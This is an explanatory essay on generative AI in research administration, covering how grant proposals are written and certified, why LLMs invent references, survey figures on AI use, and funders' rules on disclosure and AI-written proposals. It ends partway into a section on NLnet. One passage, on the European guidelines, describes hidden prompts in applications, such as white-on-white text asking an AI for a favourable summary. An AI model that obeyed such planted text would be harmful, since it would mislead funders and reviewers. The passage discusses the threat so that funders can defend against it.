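# Generative AI in Research Administration: Grant Proposals, Compliance Documents and Their Integrity

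## Who writes, checks and signs a research proposal

Public agencies and foundations award much of the world's research money by competition. A researcher writes a proposal, a university submits it, and other scientists judge it. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, researchers have used generative AI, software that produces new text, images or code in response to instructions, to write parts of these proposals. The university staff who handle the paperwork have begun to use it too. This raises questions of integrity because a proposal argues for an idea but also makes statements about money, people, data and safety that the researcher and the university are responsible for.

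The two US funders that appear most often in the debate are the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for biomedical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for research in most other sciences. According to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds*, NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and makes about 8,300 awards, so fewer than one proposal in five succeeds. NSF estimates that each proposal takes 120 hours of work, or 5.16 million hours a year in all, so it is understandable that researchers want help with the writing.

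### From first draft to final report

An NSF proposal is a good example to follow because NSF sets out its requirements in one public guide. The 2024 edition remains in force, with supplements. NSF postponed its successor while the White House budget office rewrites the rules for all federal grants, and released a draft replacement in July 2026. Comments on the draft closed on August 24, according to *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance* (Neely, 2026).

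A proposal starts with the principal investigator (PI), the researcher who leads the project and is responsible for its scientific content. The PI writes the project description, which explains in at most 15 pages what the team wants to do and why, how it will do it, and how it will know whether it succeeded. Colleagues often contribute sections, and a departmental administrator may prepare the budget.

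The draft then goes to the research office, the university staff who check, submit and manage grants. Much of the checking concerns form rather than whether the science is sound. *Chapter II* of NSF's guide, which covers preparing proposals, specifies fonts and requires one-inch margins and no more than six lines of text per vertical inch. NSF returns proposals without review if they break its instructions, and its submission website also runs automatic compliance checks.

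An authorized representative then signs the proposal, which binds the university to its certifications. At Georgia Tech (2024), for example, the representative is a contracting officer, who provides the certifications on submission. NSF requires the representative to certify that the statements in the proposal are accurate and complete, and that the university will comply with the award terms. The representative also certifies that the university enforces a policy on conflicts of interest, trains its researchers in responsible conduct, and follows federal policy on life-science research that could be misused to cause harm. One officer may sign proposals from chemists, linguists and engineers in the same week and can't judge the content of each, so the officer largely has to trust the PI.

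NSF then sends the proposal to outside scientists, who judge its intellectual merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (its potential to benefit society) and rate it from Excellent to Poor. A program officer weighs the reviews and recommends an award or a rejection. Under the draft replacement guide, recommendations would also go through a review by senior leadership and a risk review by a grants officer, and NSF could end an award because the agency's priorities had changed, according to *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026).

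If NSF makes the award, the money goes to the university, which accepts the award's terms. The PI reports on progress each year and again at the end. Those reports let someone compare what the team did with what it proposed.

### The documents in the file

Most of the following go to NSF with every full research proposal.

| Document | What it is for | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Cover sheet | Identifies the university, dates and place of work; flags human subjects, live animals, foreign partners and hazardous biology | States facts |
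| Project summary | Gives reviewers the project on one page | Persuades |
| Project description | Sets out aims, methods, expected benefits and results from earlier NSF grants | Persuades |
| References cited | Lets reviewers trace the work on which the argument rests | Supports the argument; each entry is true or false |
| Budget and justification | Gives NSF the basis for the size of the award | Argues for costs and states facts |
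| Facilities and resources | Describes equipment, support and unpaid collaborators available to the project | States facts |
| Biographical sketches | Show what each senior team member has done | Certifies |
| Current and pending support | Shows each senior member's other funding | Certifies |
| Collaborators and affiliations | Helps NSF avoid reviewers with a conflict of interest | States facts |
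| Synergistic activities | Shows senior members' wider contributions to science | Persuades |
| Mentoring plan, where needed | Says how the team will train junior researchers | Promises |
| Data management and sharing plan | Says what data the project will produce and how others will get access | Promises |
| Representative's certifications | Bind the university | Certifies |

Universities keep other compliance documents partly or wholly in their own records. An institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves research on people in the United States, requires a protocol and usually a consent form. For some projects, a specialist makes an export control determination, which establishes whether equipment, software or technical data needs a government licence before it goes abroad or to a foreign national. NIH applications are divided in the same way, but their scientific core consists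 of a page of "specific aims" and a longer "research strategy".

For AI use, whether a text persuades or instead promises or certifies something matters more than how long it is. A research plan succeeds if expert readers find the idea good and the method convincing. Fluent prose helps, and a weak paragraph mostly hurts the applicant. A data management plan or an export determination is useful only if it matches the facts about one laboratory, such as which repository will take the data, who has the password, and which student holds which passport. A program without those facts can still produce a tidy document that gives a busy checker no reason to stop. Reviewers also seldom decide a competition on such documents, so errors in them may surface only after the award.

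The authorized representative certifies the accuracy of statements across the whole proposal, so the signature also covers a false reference in the most persuasive section. But the personal certifications carry the most serious consequences. Senior team members certify that their biographical sketches and lists of other funding are accurate, current and complete. A false certification can lead to prosecution or to a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover money it paid out on false claims.

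Since April 27, 2026, NSF has required proposers to create the data management plan in its online tool instead of uploading their own document, as Akashian (2026) told researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell.

Practice elsewhere differs mainly in timing. In the United Kingdom the research office also submits on the university's behalf, but applicants to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, type much of their case for funding into an online form, including answers on ethics and data. In Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, a coordinator usually submits for a consortium of institutions in several countries. The proposal contains an ethics self-assessment, but the full data management plan normally follows some months into the project. Evaluators therefore score the proposal before some of the project's commitments have been written.

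### What the software does, and why it invents references

Most of these tools use a large language model (LLM), a program that developers train on very large amounts of text until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. To answer a request, the model makes one prediction, adds the result to the text, and predicts again from the longer text. Further training makes its answers more useful. The trained model stores a huge set of numbers that encode patterns in language and, through them, a good deal of information about the world. It doesn't keep a library of documents to look things up in.

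This explains the invented references. Suppose a PI asks for a source showing that drought reduces the variety of fungi in grassland soil. The model has processed millions of references, which follow a very regular format, so it can produce a surname common among soil ecologists, another that often appears next to it, a title in the field's usual vocabulary, a journal that publishes such work, and a volume number that fits the year. For a paper cited in thousands of other texts, the most likely sequence of words is the correct reference. On a narrow topic, many sequences are about equally likely, and the model produces one of them in the same format, worded just as confidently. It never checks the result against a catalogue. Training can make this worse, since developers often grade models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing.

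A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. When an AI system produces one, people also call it a hallucinated citation. NSF requires every reference to list all authors in order, the title, the volume, the pages and the year, but makes the web address optional. An invented reference can meet all of these requirements. The FWF, Austria's main funder of basic research, has already found inaccurate references and other AI errors in a few applications. Many current tools search the web or a database before they answer, which prevents many fabricated references, but they can still cite a real paper for a claim it does not support.

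An AI agent is a system, usually built around an LLM, that carries out a task of many steps with little human direction. It can run a search, read the results, write something, test it and revise it. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) describes one common type, tools that write and run analysis code on their own. An agent given a funding call and a folder of the PI's papers could draft the project description, build the budget in a spreadsheet and trim both to the page limits. A PI working with a chatbot sees each paragraph as it arrives, but one working with an agent may see only the finished file and so have fewer chances to notice a mistake.

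### Where AI enters, and how many researchers use it

AI can do nearly everything the PI does at the drafting stage. *The Use of Generative AI in Research Grant Applications* (2025), from SRAI, an international society of research administrators, recommends it for summarizing papers, refining research questions, formatting biographical sketches, standardizing references, preparing budget templates and turning reviewers' criticism into a revision plan. AI companies now promote their products for this work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* offers tools for grant writing among other tasks, and the company plans to extend the programme to 100,000 researchers through 2027. AI can also save a lot of time. Markin's *Playing it Smart with AI in Proposal Writing and Review* (2025) cites a British robotics lecturer who said in 2023 that ChatGPT had cut the work on a proposal from three days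 to three hours.

Research offices use AI to summarize funding calls and are testing whether it can check proposals for completeness. It can also draft reports after an award. US agencies restrict AI most strictly during review, because a reviewer who pastes a proposal into a public chatbot discloses someone else's unpublished idea. In June 2023, NIH prohibited reviewers from using generative AI to analyse or critique applications, and that December NSF barred its reviewers from uploading proposals to tools outside its own systems.

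It is hard to count the researchers who use AI for proposals, and the early survey figures are out of date. The oldest widely used figure comes from a 2023 *Nature* survey of 1,600 researchers, in which more than 15% had used AI to help write grant proposals. *Use of AI Generative Text tools in Proposal Development* (Huddy, Gachago and Deacon, 2025) still quotes this figure, although it describes the first months of ChatGPT. *Generative AI and academic scientists in US universities* (Arroyo-Machado, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey from autumn 2023, in which 65% of 232 scientists at US research universities had used generative AI in teaching or research.

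In late 2025, the publisher Elsevier reported in *Elsevier’s global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time* that 58% of researchers used AI tools at work, up from 37% in 2024, and that 41% used them to draft grant proposals. Elsevier did not specify in its announcement whether the 41% refers to all researchers or only to those who use AI. If it refers only to AI users, the share among all researchers would be about 24%.

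In October 2025, Poland's National Science Centre (NCN) surveyed PIs who had applied to it over the previous two years, and 42% said they had used generative AI (NCN, 2026). The most common use was language editing of proposals (39%), followed by preparing abstracts (18%) and translation (14%). Applicants in the two calls for early-career researchers used it more (49% and 45%) than those in the call open to everyone (37%). These figures are probably somewhat low, since applicants were reporting their AI use to the body that decides on their grants.

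A reasonable guess from the two surveys is that between a quarter and two-fifths of applicants were using AI on proposals by late 2025, many of them for editing. The share has very likely risen since, although the 2026 surveys cover research in general, not proposals specifically. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of more than 600 scientists used some form of AI every day. Anthropic's survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026 found that 81% had tried chatbots in research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. The agent users posted more grant proposals than their peers, though Anthropic notes that early adopters may have been more productive to begin with. Google and Anthropic both sell the tools they asked about. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports evidence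 from NIH and NSF proposals of a steep rise in LLM use since 2023.

Among the Polish applicants, 54% thought that nobody should use AI to develop the concept of a proposal or prepare the literature review. Yet *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that those exploring new directions often asked it to propose what to investigate. These scientists had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so the sample overstates how common such use is among scientists at large. Still, a rule that permits using AI for editing but not for ideas would forbid part of what some researchers already do.

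Ithaka S+R's *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment* (2026), a survey of 4,003 US researchers in late 2025, found that they were deeply divided over AI but shared the view that people should disclose its use.

### Three responses from funders and their critics

Funders' rules on generative AI differ, but many allow applicants to use it and hold them responsible for everything in the proposal. NSF does both and encourages applicants to disclose their use. The FWF requires disclosure when AI contributed significantly to the design or drafting. UKRI's 2024 policy, as summarized by the University of Cambridge, also bars applicants from entering other people's sensitive or personal data into AI tools.

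Under a July 2025 notice, in effect since that September, NIH will not consider proposals that AI has substantially written, which it does not regard as the applicants' original ideas. If it detects AI after an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the US Public Health Service.

Others doubt that any rule for applicants will be enough, and want to change how funders award grants. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute argued this in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*. They caution that nobody can yet say how much AI has caused the changes in the number and quality of applications. If the trends continue, they expect reviewers to face so many good proposals that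 choosing among them becomes largely arbitrary.

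## Funders that allow AI and hold the applicant responsible

Funders that allow AI and treat the whole proposal as the applicant's own work differ on whether applicants must disclose AI use.

### The case for allowing it

The Humboldt Foundation (2025), which brings researchers from other countries to work in Germany, welcomes AI as an aid to applicants. It sees text generators as the latest in a line of tools that includes word processing, automatic correction and machine translation. It thinks AI is particularly helpful to the large share of its target group who did not grow up speaking English, the dominant language of international science.

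The argument for allowing AI is about fairness as well as convenience. Clumsy writing can make a sound method look doubtful to reviewers. Well-funded groups could always pay an editor, and a chatbot gives everyone else something close to that service. *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence*, from Canada's four federal research funders (CIHR, NSERC, SSHRC and CFI), also mentions applicants who are not native speakers of English or French. The *Funders joint statement*, which Wellcome and six other UK bodies revised in June 2026, adds that AI can assist neurodivergent researchers. Australia's main funder of medical research, NHMRC (2023), hoped that AI would cut the time spent on applications and leave more for research.

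LLMs are only partly comparable to word processors. A spell-checker works on sentences that somebody has already written, but an LLM can also supply the content, and the UK funders' list of acceptable uses includes help with generating ideas and developing hypotheses. Human help is a closer comparison, since PIs have long relied on colleagues, consultants and grant writers, and reviewers rarely know who drafted which paragraph. According to *AI Usage in Proposals*, a guide from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, NASA's science directorate prohibits neither AI tools nor professional human writers, but applicants must cite any material that is not the team's own.

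Funders can be this permissive because someone is responsible for the text. The Canadian agencies hold the named applicant accountable for the complete contents of an application. Under the Australian Research Council's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the ARC's grants programs* (2026), the applicant counts as the author of everything submitted, and a senior research executive at the university certifies that all participants take responsibility for its authorship and intellectual content. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) makes proposers responsible for the accuracy and authenticity of their proposals, including anything they developed with AI. A footnote extends the policy to any content the proposer did not develop, which seems to include text written by a consultant.

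A PI is therefore responsible for an invented reference even if a chatbot produced it. In their *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Canadian agencies CIHR, NSERC, SSHRC and CFI advise applicants to verify citations in bibliographic databases, compare claims with peer-reviewed articles and ask experts to confirm the content. Doing this properly for a 15-page project description would use up much of the time that AI had saved.

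I think the best argument for this approach is that the funder doesn't need to know how the text was written.

To enforce a ban, a funder must tell AI text from human text. The Humboldt Foundation calls this neither expedient nor feasible, because it knows of no reliable detection software and expects any that appears to go out of date quickly. If a funder instead holds applicants responsible for what they submit, it can check their statements against the facts without knowing who or what drafted them. This rule also doesn't need rewriting each time the models improve.

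The weakness of holding applicants responsible is that responsibility only matters once somebody finds the mistake. A reviewer may spot a fake reference in their own specialty but miss a paragraph describing a procedure the laboratory never considered. A PI who has skimmed a fluent draft can also sign it in good faith.

### Funders that ask for no disclosure

For the time being, the Humboldt Foundation does not require applicants to say whether they used AI, mainly because it funds people rather than projects. The research outline, where AI could do most of the writing, is one item among several, and the applicant's career and publications count equally. The foundation also asks the applicant's host in Germany to describe how they came into contact with the applicant and the research proposal, which may indicate how much of the proposal is the applicant's own.

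The foundation also ran its own tests and concluded that current AI systems could not independently develop proposals that would convince specialists, who judge them especially on originality and innovation. It therefore saw no significant risk that an applicant would deceive it.

These tests are weak support for a lasting policy. The foundation published its conclusion without saying how many proposals it generated, which models it used or who judged the results. It also tested AI working independently, while the more likely case is a competent scientist using AI to present a middling idea very well. The result dates from 2025 at the latest, and the foundation itself expected developers to quickly fix the models' weaknesses in reasoning and sourcing. By October 2026, the European Commission was citing mathematical problems solved with or by AI as an example of AI's more advanced uses in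 research. The argument about funding people has held up better, but it is of little help to a funder such as NSF, which funds projects and whose reviewers mostly judge the proposal.

Canada's federal funders now follow the same rule. They set up a panel of eight experts in November 2023, and in November 2024 they issued guidance that required applicants to state whether they had used generative AI, according to Brittany Amell's report on Canadian open-scholarship policy. The agencies have since dropped the requirement. In their *Updated Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, CIHR, NSERC, SSHRC and CFI say they wanted to reduce the administrative burden on researchers and that detailed disclosures had become more complex to monitor and enforce.

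Canadian applicants must still cite the original sources when AI leads them to works that significantly inform the application. This is different from disclosing AI use, but SRAI confused the two in October 2025 when it told research administrators that the Canadian agencies require researchers to disclose AI use by citing and acknowledging all their sources.

### Funders that ask for it

Since December 14, 2023, NSF has encouraged proposers to state in the project description how much they used generative AI and how they used it. NSF explained that it first wanted to understand how researchers use the technology, so that it could keep administrative requirements to a minimum. The project description is a little unfortunate as a place for this disclosure because its page limit means that text about AI leaves less room for the science.

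In Australia, the ARC and NHMRC both introduced revised policies on April 28, 2026. The ARC, which funds most fields outside medicine, accepts that applicants may use AI for tasks such as testing ideas, improving language and summarizing text, and expects them to be transparent about this when it asks. NHMRC allows applicants to use AI as a support tool. Its 2023 policy already made applicants and their universities accountable for AI's errors, and its *Revised policy on use of generative artificial intelligence in grant applications* (2026) puts more weight on human review of AI output, checks for bias and careful handling of information. In *Statement from the CEOs of ARC and NHMRC*, Wesselingh and Roessner (2026) say applicants should enter only the minimum necessary information into AI tools and treat it as potentially public.

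The UK funders issued their first joint statement in September 2023. Writing for Cancer Research UK, Smith (2023) reported in *Research funders agree joint approach to generative AI in funding applications* that applicants must clearly cite and acknowledge any AI they use. In the June 2026 revision, acknowledging AI output is "best practice", and applicants must check each funder's own policy for specific requirements. The funders do not list this as a change, so the difference may be partly due to Smith's paraphrase.

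The listed changes include a definition of generative AI and examples of what applicants may and may not do with it. The eight acceptable uses include translating an application into English and generating an abstract. The prohibited uses include faking references, misrepresenting qualifications, and generating a whole application or a section of one "without human involvement". The requirement for human involvement is easy to meet, because a PI who leaves the drafting to an AI agent, reads the result and changes a paragraph could reasonably claim to have been involved.

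UKRI signed the joint statement but also has its own, more detailed policy. Its *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* divides the same eight examples into minimal and substantive uses. The minimal uses, which applicants need not disclose, are translation, improving English, and formatting or cutting words. The substantive uses are help with ideas or hypotheses, analysing data and text, comparing literature, writing code and generating an abstract. UKRI expects applicants to be transparent about AI use, but it describes the substantive uses as ones that "could be declared", so it is somewhat unclear how firm the expectation is. Applicants may not use generative AI in interviews.

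If an investigation upholds an allegation of misconduct involving AI, even in part, UKRI may reject the application, bar the person from applying again, even indefinitely, and end or reclaim funding. Cancer Research UK may also discontinue an application or a grant, according to its *Use of generative AI in funding applications*.

The DFG, Germany's largest research funder, has called for disclosure of AI use since its first guidelines in September 2023 (*AI and ChatGPT in Science and the Humanities*). Under *AI in Proposal Preparation*, applicants state which generative models they used, for what purpose and to what extent. Tools that do not affect the content, such as grammar checkers and translation programs, are exempt. In *Use of Generative Models for Text and Image Creation*, the DFG justifies the rule by the methodological transparency and traceability it expects of research in general.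 A few sentences are enough, and applicants do not have to mark individual passages.

According to UCCS, which quotes the rule, the US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) requires applicants to mark AI-generated text with footnotes or marginal notes, and may declare an application ineligible if they don't. The rule works well enough for a pasted paragraph but is much harder to apply to a passage that the PI drafted, a chatbot rewrote and the PI then revised twice. NASA asks applicants to state the tool, its version, the date and time of use, and what it contributed. The Department of Energy has no department-wide rule requiring disclosure.

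| Funder | What applicants may do with AI | Disclosure | If they break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humboldt Foundation | Use it as an aid | Not required | No penalty specific to AI |
| CIHR, NSERC, SSHRC and CFI | Draft, summarize and translate | Not required, but applicants cite sources that AI found | Existing rules on responsible conduct apply |
| NSF | Prepare proposals, with no list of permitted uses | Encouraged | Misconduct rules apply |
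| Australian Research Council | Test ideas, improve language, summarize | When the funder asks | The national research code applies |
| UKRI | Most tasks, but not whole sections without human involvement | Expected for substantive use | Rejection, exclusion or loss of funding, if misconduct is upheld |
| DFG | Use is generally permitted | Required if AI affects the content | Principles of good research practice apply |
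| NEH, as quoted by UCCS | Use it as a writing aid | Required, passage by passage | NEH may declare the application ineligible |

NSF's definition of misconduct names AI tools for awards made since December 8, 2025, according to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*.

### The European guidelines

The European Commission has tried to give all of these bodies a common reference by launching guidelines in 2024. It developed them with the European Research Area Forum, a policy forum of national governments, the Commission and research organizations. A fourth version, the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), came out in October 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and a funder's own requirements take precedence over them.

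The Commission addresses researchers, research organizations and funders in separate chapters, but the same principles apply to all three. Researchers should consider whether AI is the right tool for a task, and they remain ultimately responsible for the output, although their institutions share the accountability. The Commission encourages institutions to adapt the guidelines to their circumstances and keep their measures proportionate. It calls confidentiality "non-negotiable" and considers disclosure necessary for trust. It agrees with every funder in the table on responsibility, but its position on disclosure is closer to the DFG's than to those of the Humboldt Foundation or the Canadian agencies.

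The Commission published a second version of its guidelines in April 2025 and a third on May 8, 2026. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026) described the latest revision as limited and technical. According to BayFOR's *Updated ERA Living Guidelines on the Responsible Use of Generative AI*, the new version adds that organizations using AI in their internal processes should take account of hidden prompts in material they receive, especially applications and proposals. A hidden prompt is an instruction that a human reader won't notice but an AI system may follow. For instance, an applicant could ask for a favourable summary in white type on a white page. Holding the applicant responsible for the visible text does not protect a funder against this, so the funder also has to check the file for hidden instructions.

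The Commission also discusses AI agents in the October version. It maintains that "AI does not change the principles of responsible research" and presents its recommendations as translating existing expectations rather than adding new requirements.

### Does disclosure achieve anything?

Researchers in the Ithaka S+R survey broadly supported disclosure as a safeguard, but Canada's reversal suggests that a disclosure rule is harder to administer than it sounds.

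Disclosure rules are hard to enforce because funders usually can't tell whether an applicant used AI. An applicant who says nothing runs little risk, so the statements may come mostly from scrupulous applicants. NSF also wanted to learn how researchers use AI, but those who volunteer the information are probably the ones who think their use is harmless, so voluntary disclosure would make AI use look more harmless than it is.

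Many applicants who use AI have nothing to disclose, so counting the statements wouldn't show whether applicants follow the rule. In the Polish survey, the most common use was language editing, which UKRI and the DFG both exempt. Preparing abstracts, at 18%, is closer to what UKRI calls substantive. A funder with similar applicants and rules like UKRI's might therefore expect statements from roughly a fifth of them, perhaps more now that use has grown. A much lower figure would suggest that applicants were withholding disclosures or hadn't understood the rule.

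Applicants may misunderstand which uses of AI count. Amell asks whether brainstorming with a chatbot or using a translation program such as DeepL would have counted under Canada's 2024 guidance. John Willinsky of Stanford University, whom she quotes, points out that AI is now part of almost any search and of automatic correction, so researchers may use it without consciously choosing to. He suggests borrowing from the standards for plagiarism and concentrating on cases where somebody formally prompts an LLM for information or analysis. The DFG and UKRI instead exempt help with language and ask only about content. Either approach would make it easier for honest applicants to comply.

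Neither approach would catch a dishonest applicant. Defenders of disclosure can point out that research already depends on honest declarations, for example about conflicts of interest, and that a false declaration gives the funder something definite to act on. But undeclared chatbot use is harder to detect than undeclared income from a company, because the income tends to leave records that an investigator can find, while a chatbot conversation seldom leaves any that a funder can see.

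Applicants may also reasonably fear that reviewers will mark them down, since reviewers often have to separate proposals of similar quality and may use any reason to do so. The Canadian panel advised the agencies to explain why they were asking, assure applicants that their answers would not hurt their review, and say whether reviewers would see them. Amell notes that the agencies left this out of the 2024 guidance. She also asks how funders can avoid disadvantaging linguistic minorities and applicants from poorer institutions, who may rely on AI more.

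Funders can either tell reviewers to ignore an applicant's disclosure of AI use or withhold it from them. The DFG promises that AI use does not affect how it assesses a proposal, and UKRI forbids its reviewers even to speculate about it. The Academy of Medical Sciences, a British funder of medical research, may ask applicants for a summary of their AI use but does not share it with reviewers or panels. Withholding the information is safer, because people find it hard to disregard something they have just read. DFG and NSF applicants put their statements in the proposal itself, where reviewers will see them. Exempting translation and language editing also helps, since many of the applicants with the most to lose from disclosure then have nothing to declare.

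But if the statement has no effect on the decision, why does a funder want it? John Maxwell of Simon Fraser University, also quoted by Amell, asks what a reviewer would do with the fact that an applicant had used AI, and on what grounds they would treat the application differently. The Academy of Medical Sciences wants to monitor how often applicants use AI and for what, though an anonymous survey could do that too and might get franker replies. The DFG has a stronger reason, because a reviewer who knows that an LLM summarized the literature or analysed the pilot data can better judge how far to rely on the result, just as they would want to know which statistical method the team had used. This justifies disclosing AI that affected the content of the science, but not AI that tidied the prose. It also works only if reviewers see the statement and take it into account, which seems to conflict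 with promises that AI use makes no difference. The DFG could reconcile the two by telling reviewers to judge the method and not the use of AI as such, though reviewers may struggle to separate them.

Disclosure statements also have to be specific. UCCS offers its researchers a ready-made paragraph that says AI tools assisted in "drafting and refining portions of the proposal text" and that the authors developed all the ideas, methods and technical content. It names no tool and describes the extent of use only vaguely, so it would not satisfy the DFG or NASA. An applicant who pasted it in without thinking could also make a false claim about who developed the ideas, for example after asking a chatbot to suggest hypotheses, which the UK funders allow.

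## Funders that refuse proposals written by AI

NIH, the Dutch foundation NLnet and China's Ministry of Science and Technology object to proposals that AI has largely written. None of them bans AI from research as a whole, and NIH lets applicants use it for some of the work on a proposal.

### Originality and workload

One reason funders refuse AI-written proposals is that they award grants for the applicants' own ideas. Reviewers score a proposal highly partly because they think the people who came up with the project can probably carry it out. If the idea came from a chatbot, the proposal is much weaker evidence of the team's ability.

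AI-written proposals also overload reviewers. Few people will spend weeks writing up a project they don't believe in, so the effort of writing used to keep out many half-formed ideas. AI removes much of that effort, but reviewers still have to read the proposals.

These two reasons support different rules. Overload would be a problem even if every AI-written proposal were good, and a funder can deal with it by limiting how many applications each person submits. Such a limit does little to protect originality, which would matter even if AI wrote only a few proposals. NIH introduced both kinds of rule at once.

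### What NIH put in its notice

NIH (2025) released notice NOT-OD-25-132, on fairness and originality in applications, on July 17, 2025. It applies from the September 25, 2025 receipt date.

NIH had seen PIs submit large numbers of applications, some possibly generated with AI. It says it has evidence that AI tools enabled PIs to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, but it did not name anyone, describe the evidence or disclose whether any of these applications won funding. Such cases were certainly rare. *Apply Responsibly* (2025), NIH's explanation of the policy for researchers, reports that only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024.

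NIH says AI may be appropriate "for limited aspects or in specific circumstances", but does not list them. It reminds applicants that using AI can lead to plagiarism, fabricated citations and other misconduct. In the later explanation, NIH says the permitted use is meant to reduce administrative burden.

The central clause covers applications that are "substantially developed by AI" or contain sections that are. NIH will not consider either to be the applicants' original ideas. The clause doesn't state what happens to these applications, but NIH added in its explanation that it will not consider them at all. Because the clause extends to single sections, a PI who wrote nine-tenths of a proposal could still have the whole proposal excluded from consideration.

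The last part of the AI policy covers grants that NIH has already awarded. When NIH refers a case to ORI, it doesn't have to wait for ORI's finding before disallowing costs, withholding future awards, suspending all or part of the grant, or terminating it.

This NIH clause refers to "the detection of AI" without the word "substantially". Taken literally, it could let even a permitted grammar edit set off an investigation. NIH presumably meant use that breaks the policy, and NIH (2026) has since told researchers that it does not plan to raise concerns about AI used in line with responsible research practices.

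### Six applications a year

NIH also accepts no more than six applications per PI per calendar year. The notice exempts only training grants (activity codes beginning with T) and R13 conference grants. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) and University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025) summarize NIH's later FAQs, which add exemptions and explain how NIH counts applications.

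| | Counts toward the six | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Type of application | New, renewal, resubmission, revision | Administrative supplements, non-competing renewals, Type 4 and Type 7 applications |
| Type of grant | Most research grants | T grants, R13, R25, loan repayment programmes, X01 applications that do not go to an Advisory Council |
| Investigator's role | Sole PI, or one of several PIs | Co-investigator, mentor, lead of a subaward, other senior staff |
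| Stage reached | Passed administrative review, even if withdrawn after peer review | Rejected at administrative review |

An application with three PIs counts toward the limit of six for each of them. An application rejected at administrative review, for example because it lacks a justification for foreign work, does not count toward the limit (Indiana University, 2025). If NIH also rejected AI-written applications at that stage, they presumably would not count either, but the notice and the summaries of the FAQs don't cover this case.

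NIH counts an application toward the limit for the calendar year in which one of its Advisory Councils is due to consider it, even if the PI submitted it the year before. The councils give applications a second review, after outside scientists have reviewed them. An application that a PI submitted in October 2025 went to the January 2026 council and counted toward 2026. According to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, the 2026 limit covered due dates from September 25, 2025 to May 7, 2026, and the 2027 limit covers those from May 25, 2026 to May 7, 2027. An application submitted in December 2026 therefore counts toward the 2027 limit.

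The annual limit on applications was easy to misread. Ohio State University, in *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*, counted applications by submission date, which would have allowed a PI to submit six in the last months of 2025 and six more in 2026. Under the FAQs, the six from autumn 2025 would have used up the 2026 allowance.

The limit is much easier to enforce than the clause on AI text, because NIH only has to count applications, not determine whether AI wrote them. But it affects only PIs who would otherwise submit more than six applications a year. A PI who used to submit two and now submits four with AI's help stays within the limit, and if thousands of PIs do the same, reviewers' workload rises a great deal without anyone breaking the rule. A PI who reaches six can also be a co-investigator on applications that colleagues lead, although a colleague must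 then be willing to take responsibility for the project.

### Three cases under the notice

A PI who writes the whole research strategy and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar seems to be using AI for only a "limited aspect" of the proposal, and NIH confirmed in May 2026 that researchers may use AI to edit or polish text if their institution's policies allow it. The rule is harder to apply if the PI writes in Portuguese and has an LLM translate everything, because the PI developed every idea but the LLM chose nearly every English word. Since NIH wrote "developed" and not "written", and gave originality as its reason, the notice probably allows translation. But it does not mention translation, and a checker who sees only the English text can't tell a translated proposal from a generated one.

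In the second case, an LLM drafts the project's significance section from the PI's notes, and the PI then rewrites it. The notice doesn't specify whether the rule applies to the first draft or the final text, how much rewriting is enough, or whether an LLM has "developed" a section when the PI supplied the argument and the evidence. Universities and societies have interpreted the rule differently. UCSF has its PIs certify that the *final* application is not substantially developed by AI, which favours a PI who rewrote thoroughly. Seger (2025), in *NIH Reiterates Appropriate Use of AI in Developing Grant Applications*, told members of a federation of biological societies that NIH would refuse applications with "significant portions" developed by AI, which is closer to a measure of quantity. A cautious PI would write the draft first and then use AI to edit it, because NIH clearly permits that.

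In the third case, the PI asks an LLM for a set of specific aims and pastes them in. This breaks the rule on any reading, because the aims page is a section and contains the ideas on which the rest of the application depends. If the PI instead asks for twenty sets, picks the best and writes it up from scratch, the application contains no AI prose, but its central idea still came from the LLM. Given NIH's reason for the policy, this should be at least as serious as pasting. One could object that scientists have always taken ideas from colleagues and conference talks, and that picking one good idea out of twenty takes expertise. The notice does not resolve this disagreement.

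NIH wants to protect original ideas, but AI-detection software examines wording. A translated proposal with original aims is therefore more likely to attract suspicion than a rewritten proposal with borrowed aims.

The FAQ points that Wake Forest and the University of Maryland shared concern the six-application limit and do not define "substantially developed".

### NLnet: from a log of prompts to a near-ban

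NLnet funds open-source software and other technology for an open internet, using its own money and funds it manages for bodies such as the European Commission (*Apply for funding before November 3rd 2026*, 2026). It first allowed applicants to use AI if they documented it, but dropped that policy within a year.

NLnet (2025) announced its first AI policy in August 2025 to address falling quality and what it called AI plagiarism. It also argued that AI strengthens an urge to develop technology faster, and with fewer people, than is responsible. Applicants could use AI if they disclosed it and kept a "prompt provenance log". Under the policy that took effect on December 8, 2025 (NLnet, 2025), the log had to record the model, the dates and times, the prompts and the unedited output. This is far more than any of the disclosure rules in the previous section require. An evaluator could compare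 the log with the proposal to see what the applicant had added.

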